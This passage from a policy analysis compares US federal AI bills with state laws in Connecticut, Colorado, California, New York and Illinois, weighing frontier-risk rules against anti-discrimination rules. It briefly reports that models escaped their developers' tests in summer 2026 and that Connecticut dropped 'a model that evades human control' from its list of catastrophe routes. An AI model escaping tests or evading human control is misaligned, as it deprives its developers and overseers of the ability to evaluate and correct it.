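In the letter, consumer groups agreed that advanced AI poses catastrophic and perhaps existential risks. They listed whistleblower protection and children's safety as other subjects for Congress but didn't mention discrimination. Three months earlier, Public Citizen had criticised the House draft for the same omission. The groups called their requests a minimum, so leaving out discrimination doesn't mean they had lost interest in it. Preserving state powers, as they demanded, would also help protect state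 civil-rights laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon after. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues compared the two proposals with Trahan's revised bill. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

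| Proposal | Main frontier rules | Republican support | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Audits every six months; three-year suspension of some state laws | Obernolte | Draft; its frontier core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; narrower preemption | Three sponsors | Introduced in the House |
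| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | None formally | Proposed; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release; evaluations by independent organisations | None | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; limits on how fast abilities grow | Maloy | Discussion draft |

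The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would let CAISI require a company to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of developing them. Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They see timing as its biggest problem because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

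The sponsors presented these proposals as protection against threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention discrimination in their statements in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A press release may leave out smaller provisions, and a bill's effect can depend on its definitions. For example, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might help a job applicant rejected because of a model's biased ranking, but only if the law treated the ranking as such an action and discrimination as a harm.

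### The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act

The main civil-rights bill, by contrast, leaves out frontier risk. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in December 2025, as S. 3308 in the Senate and H.R. 6356 in the House. Markey had sponsored an earlier version in 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended.

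The bill covers algorithms that make or help make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It would prohibit developers and deployers from offering or using them in ways that discriminate, including through unjustified disparate impact.

Before releasing a hiring tool, a developer would also have to check whether it could plausibly cause harm and, if so, hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation. The supermarket that used the tool would have to assess its effects each year and bring in an independent auditor if it found signs of harm.

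The bill includes a private right of action, so people could sue companies that broke it, as could the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. A rejected applicant could rely on a gap in pass rates between groups without proving intent to discriminate. The company could defend a tool that served a legitimate need if no less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

The bill would extend disparate-impact liability beyond employers to the companies that make the tools, and the required audits would produce evidence that applicants now struggle to get. Private lawsuits matter more now that federal agencies give disparate-impact cases low priority. They also make the bill harder for businesses to accept, because anyone harmed by a company's software could sue it, in addition to a regulator with limited staff.

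The bill went to committee and does not appear to have received a vote in either chamber. It also seems to have had no Republican sponsors.

### Whether separation helped

Frontier proposals, but not the civil-rights bill, gained Republican sponsors in 2026. This is limited evidence for separating the agendas, even for people who care most about frontier risk, because some Republicans had already backed the AI Safety Institute bill in 2024, while Biden's combined order was in force.

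Events probably did more to change minds in 2026. Mythos showed in April what a model could do to computer security, and models escaped from their developers' tests that summer. One year is not enough to tell how Republicans would have reacted to narrow frontier bills without those incidents, or to a combined bill after them.

Some Republicans also made their support conditional on preemption, meaning limits on state laws. Obernolte's draft paired frontier rules with preemption, where Biden's order had paired them with civil-rights protections. As with other packages, some people who wanted the frontier rules opposed the whole draft because they disliked the preemption. Not every Republican insists on preemption. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

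Separating the two agendas has done little for civil rights at the federal level. Markey and Clarke's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress under any title, and adding it to a frontier bill might have driven away that bill's Republican sponsors without winning enough votes for the package. The civil-rights bill's failure to advance is therefore weak evidence that it needed frontier-risk provisions, but stronger evidence against the hope that such a bill would advance more easily once critics could no longer associate it with talk of catastrophe.

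The December 2025 order put state laws on both subjects at risk, which gave safety and consumer groups a shared reason to oppose it. Their resistance may have helped remove preemption from the three leading frontier bills. If Congress passed any of them in that form, states could keep stronger frontier laws, and the bill would threaten state rules on discrimination less than the June draft did. But the order does not depend on Congress, and the Justice Department can still sue states while the bills are pending. Any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

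## US states try combined and separate laws, 2024 to 2026

States kept passing AI laws while Congress argued about overriding them. Connecticut put civil-rights and frontier-risk provisions into one law in 2026. Colorado's 2024 law covered only discrimination, and California, New York and Illinois passed separate laws on frontier models.

### Connecticut's two failed bills

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, spent three years trying to pass an AI law in Connecticut. His 2024 bill dealt mainly with discrimination by algorithms. It passed the Senate by 24 votes to 12, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senate Passes Landmark AI Legislation* (2024). Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, then threatened a veto because he worried that the bill would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier (Newsday,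 2024). The House never voted on the bill.

The 2025 bill at first required companies to assess the impact of AI systems that helped make decisions about jobs, housing or loans, and to take other steps against discrimination. On the day of the Senate vote, Maroney offered to replace these duties with protection from punitive damages for companies that followed recognised standards. By that night he had removed the discrimination sections to win Republican votes, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. Democratic senator Gary Winfield voted for what remained but said it had a "glaring hole", as quoted in News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*.

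The House didn't vote on that bill either, because Lamont threatened another veto. Removing the civil-rights duties had won over Republicans but not the governor. He said he objected to a "patchwork quilt" of state rules and their effect on business. The 2025 bill would also have created a state AI safety institute, but there is little sign that this caused its failure.

### The deal of 2026

Maroney's third bill, Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), covered automated decisions about jobs but not about housing, lending or health care. It also protected whistleblowers at frontier developers and regulated companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user.

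Maroney then added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested. One called for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under lighter rules. The other dealt with children's use of social media and chatbots. CT Mirror (2026) reported after the House vote that the additions showed the governor was willing to let his proposals pass or fail with Maroney's.

Maroney gave a more practical reason for the merger. He told CT Mirror (2026) on the day of the Senate debate that the session was nearly over, so "we're trying to combine where we can". Republican senator Rob Sampson complained that he had just received the bill, which was the third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours. Reynolds and Hanson found a similar lack of public scrutiny in congressional packages.

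The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 4 on 21 April 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). The House passed it on 1 May by 131 to 17, with three members absent, as recorded in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote for SB-5 Roll Call Number 176* (2026). All 17 opponents were Republicans, but 32 other Republicans voted for it. Lamont signed the bill on 27 May.

Legislators voted on the whole package, so the vote totals don't show which parts they wanted. In testimony recorded in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), business groups objected mainly to the employment rules, which they called unnecessary and burdensome. Unions supported those rules and wanted workers to be able to sue. The frontier section was less controversial, although a consortium of colleges and other organisations worried that it might cover university researchers.

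The frontier section therefore seems to have lost the bill few votes, but there is no sign that it won many. Lamont's support mattered more, and his known priorities were the sandbox and protections for children.

### What employers have to do

*An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), enacted by the Connecticut General Assembly, regulates software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone. A factor is substantial if it "meaningfully alters the outcome". The law excludes decisions about scheduling and productivity monitoring.

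From 1 October 2027, a supermarket that uses a tool to rank job applicants will have to give each applicant a written notice before making a decision. The notice must include:

- the tool's trade name and purpose, and the kind of decision
- the categories of personal data it analyses, how it assesses them and where they came from
- the supermarket's contact details

If the software company marketed or sold the tool for such decisions, it must give the supermarket the information needed for the notice. Either company can withhold trade secrets, but it must say so and explain why.

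A rejected applicant will know that software assessed her, but SB 5 gives her no right to learn why it ranked her low. The law also doesn't require the supermarket to test the tool for bias or offer a human review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* contrasts the law with other frameworks that require bias audits or risk assessments.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, using the state's law on unfair business practices. For violations before the end of 2027, the attorney general can first give a company 60 days to correct the problem. This option covers only the first three months in which employers have to send notices.

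SB 5 also amended Connecticut's human-rights law, effective 1 October 2026. An employer accused of discrimination can't cite its use of automated software as a defense. The state's human-rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results.

Suppose the supermarket's own test shows that the tool passes white applicants far more often than Black applicants. The test may help the supermarket's defence if it replaces the tool, but may hurt that defence if it keeps using the tool. Employers therefore have some reason to test, but also some reason to avoid creating evidence that they then ignore.

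This is the strongest civil-rights provision in SB 5's employment rules, because it applies to discrimination itself. It was also a small concession for Lamont, who had argued that existing discrimination laws already covered AI. His own 2025 bill would have made that explicit.

### What frontier developers have to do

SB 5 defines a frontier developer as a company that does business in Connecticut and trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for later changes, such as fine-tuning. The developer in the earlier hiring example would be exempt, as it was under Biden's order, unless it used another 6.4 × 10^25 operations to improve the model.

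The law prohibits these companies from having rules, policies or contracts that allow retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

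SB 5 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an internal system for anonymous employee reports by 1 January 2027. Developers must update the employee who made a report on any investigation. At least every quarter, they must also share the reports with officers and directors, except any officers or directors a report accuses. SB 5 doesn't require developers to tell the state about the reports.

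For example, a biosecurity tester might find that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a pathogen. She could report this anonymously, and her employer couldn't use a company policy to punish her for it. But the company could still release the model without breaking SB 5, because the law sets no safety standard.

SB 5's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Because SB 5 bans policies and contracts that allow retaliation, a court might have to decide whether a single dismissal without such a policy breaks the law.

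The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, and the company can't delay that order by appealing. The threat of a court order is probably more effective than the fine.

### What came out before the vote

The Senate's final amendment weakened both halves of the bill. The left-hand version below is from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5*, dated 2 April 2026.

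| Subject | Committee version | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for rejecting an applicant | The employer explains the main reasons and the software's role | No such duty |
| Data the applicant didn't provide | She can examine and correct them | No such right |
| Discriminatory use of hiring software | An explicit ban | Use of software is no defence under existing law |
| Failure to give notice | A discriminatory practice, so the applicant can complain to the human-rights commission | Only the attorney general can act |
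| An employee's report of catastrophic danger | The developer investigates and immediately eliminates any danger it confirms | The developer gives "reasonable updates" |
| A model that evades human control | One of the listed routes to catastrophe | No longer on the list |

Maroney told Pluribus News that the governor's office had asked him to remove the explanation for rejected applicants (*Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*). The state's main business lobby also worked to narrow the bill, according to CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026). The reasons for the frontier cuts are less clear. Negotiators loosened both sets of rules in the same amendment, so they don't appear to have weakened one to strengthen the other.

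The amendment did add some protection against the government's use of AI. A later edition of the *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes new limits on state agencies and a duty to assess the impact of AI systems they acquire. Connecticut therefore requires more of its agencies than of private employers, much as Biden's order did at the federal level.

### Colorado's civil-rights law

Maroney's 2024 bill failed in Connecticut but became a model for Colorado, which passed SB 24-205 that May. The law covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It had no frontier-risk provisions.

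Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination by these systems. Discrimination included unlawful unequal effects as well as deliberate bias. A large employer using a hiring tool would have needed a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments. It would also have had to tell applicants about the tool, explain any rejection, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal to a person. Only the attorney general could sue under the law.

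Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law despite public reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law, arguing partly that it violated the company's right to free speech. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it prohibited some unequal treatment but allowed AI systems that aimed to increase diversity. Trump had already singled out the law for criticism in his December 2025 order.

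The speech argument is easier to make for a chatbot's answer about politics than for a hiring tool's score. A score that decides who gets an interview looks more like part of the employer's conduct, which discrimination law already regulates. The law firm Akerman nevertheless described the 2024 law as an attempt to tell developers what their models should say or do.

Colorado legislators replaced the law before it took effect. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* dates the replacement, SB 26-189, to 15 May 2026, weeks after the lawsuit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new version, like Connecticut's law, emphasizes disclosure and written notice.

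The lawsuit and federal pressure probably made the changes more urgent, but they can't explain why Colorado started to retreat. Polis had expressed doubts in 2024, and legislators postponed the law months before Trump's order. Lamont had similar concerns about Maroney's bills before any lawsuit. A simpler explanation is that both governors worried about the burden on local businesses. Colorado's experience is also evidence against blaming frontier rules for the weakness of civil-rights laws, since SB 24-205 had no frontier rules.

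### Three frontier laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a frontier bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027.

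All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. The laws also protect whistleblowers, which is the only part of this approach that Connecticut adopted.

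In Illinois, the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework. The developer must review the document every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement.

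Akerman compares this approach to securities law, in which companies disclose their risks and leave investors to judge them. If the developer in the pathogen example has promised not to release such a model without safeguards, a state can enforce that promise. The state can enforce much less if the developer's framework sets a very high threshold for what counts as dangerous. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks.

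Illinois also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and developers must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Because the audits check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, they should reveal broken commitments but may do little to strengthen a weak framework.

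*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the technology industry's fierce lobbying in Illinois. The removal of New York's audit requirement shows that frontier rules can lose important parts even without civil-rights provisions attached.

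Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to work towards a "de facto" national standard. A company that already publishes a framework for California loses little when another state requires a similar one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

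### Comparing the laws

| Law | Agenda | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 5 | Both | Notice to job applicants; protection for frontier whistleblowers | Partly in force; hiring notices start in October 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Civil rights | Reasonable care against discrimination; impact assessments | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Civil rights | Mainly disclosure and notice | Enacted in May 2026 |
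| California SB 53 | Frontier risk | Published safety frameworks; incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier risk | Published safety frameworks; incident reports | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier risk | The same, with yearly audits from 2028 | Starts in January 2027 |

Three states enacted frontier rules separately, so these rules didn't need civil-rights provisions to pass. Those laws are also much stronger than the frontier section of SB 5. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a thousand times Connecticut's limit. This difference doesn't show that combining the agendas weakened Connecticut's rules, because Maroney never proposed a full frontier law in 2026, and even the committee's version left out public safety frameworks.

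How strict a law's requirements were predicts its fate better than whether it combined civil-rights protections with frontier-risk rules. Governors rejected or helped to weaken laws that required companies to prevent harm, whether discrimination, as in Connecticut and Colorado, or catastrophe, as in California. They accepted laws that mostly required companies to disclose information, though the Illinois audits are a partial exception.

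Civil-rights rules for AI also exist in states that passed separate frontier laws. California and Illinois have amended employment or human-rights laws to cover automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools. Even as his main AI bill was failing in Connecticut, Maroney got some housing protections into a 2025 privacy law.

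These comparisons can't isolate the effect of combining the agendas. There is only one combined law, and in the same year that Maroney added the frontier section, he also narrowed the civil-rights rules from his earlier bills and included Lamont's priorities. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all five states, so the cases are also weak evidence of what Republican states would accept.

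The states also differed in industry presence and timing. Hiring rules affect employers in every state, while most frontier developers are in California, so Connecticut and Illinois could regulate those developers at little cost to local businesses. But California passed its frontier law first, so having the industry nearby doesn't always prevent regulation. Colorado acted in 2024, before opposition to state AI laws became federal policy, while Illinois legislators voted a month after Anthropic announced Mythos.

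It is also too early to compare how well the laws work. California's law has been in force for 11 months, but Connecticut employers don't have to send their first notices until October 2027, and Illinois developers don't need auditors until 2028.
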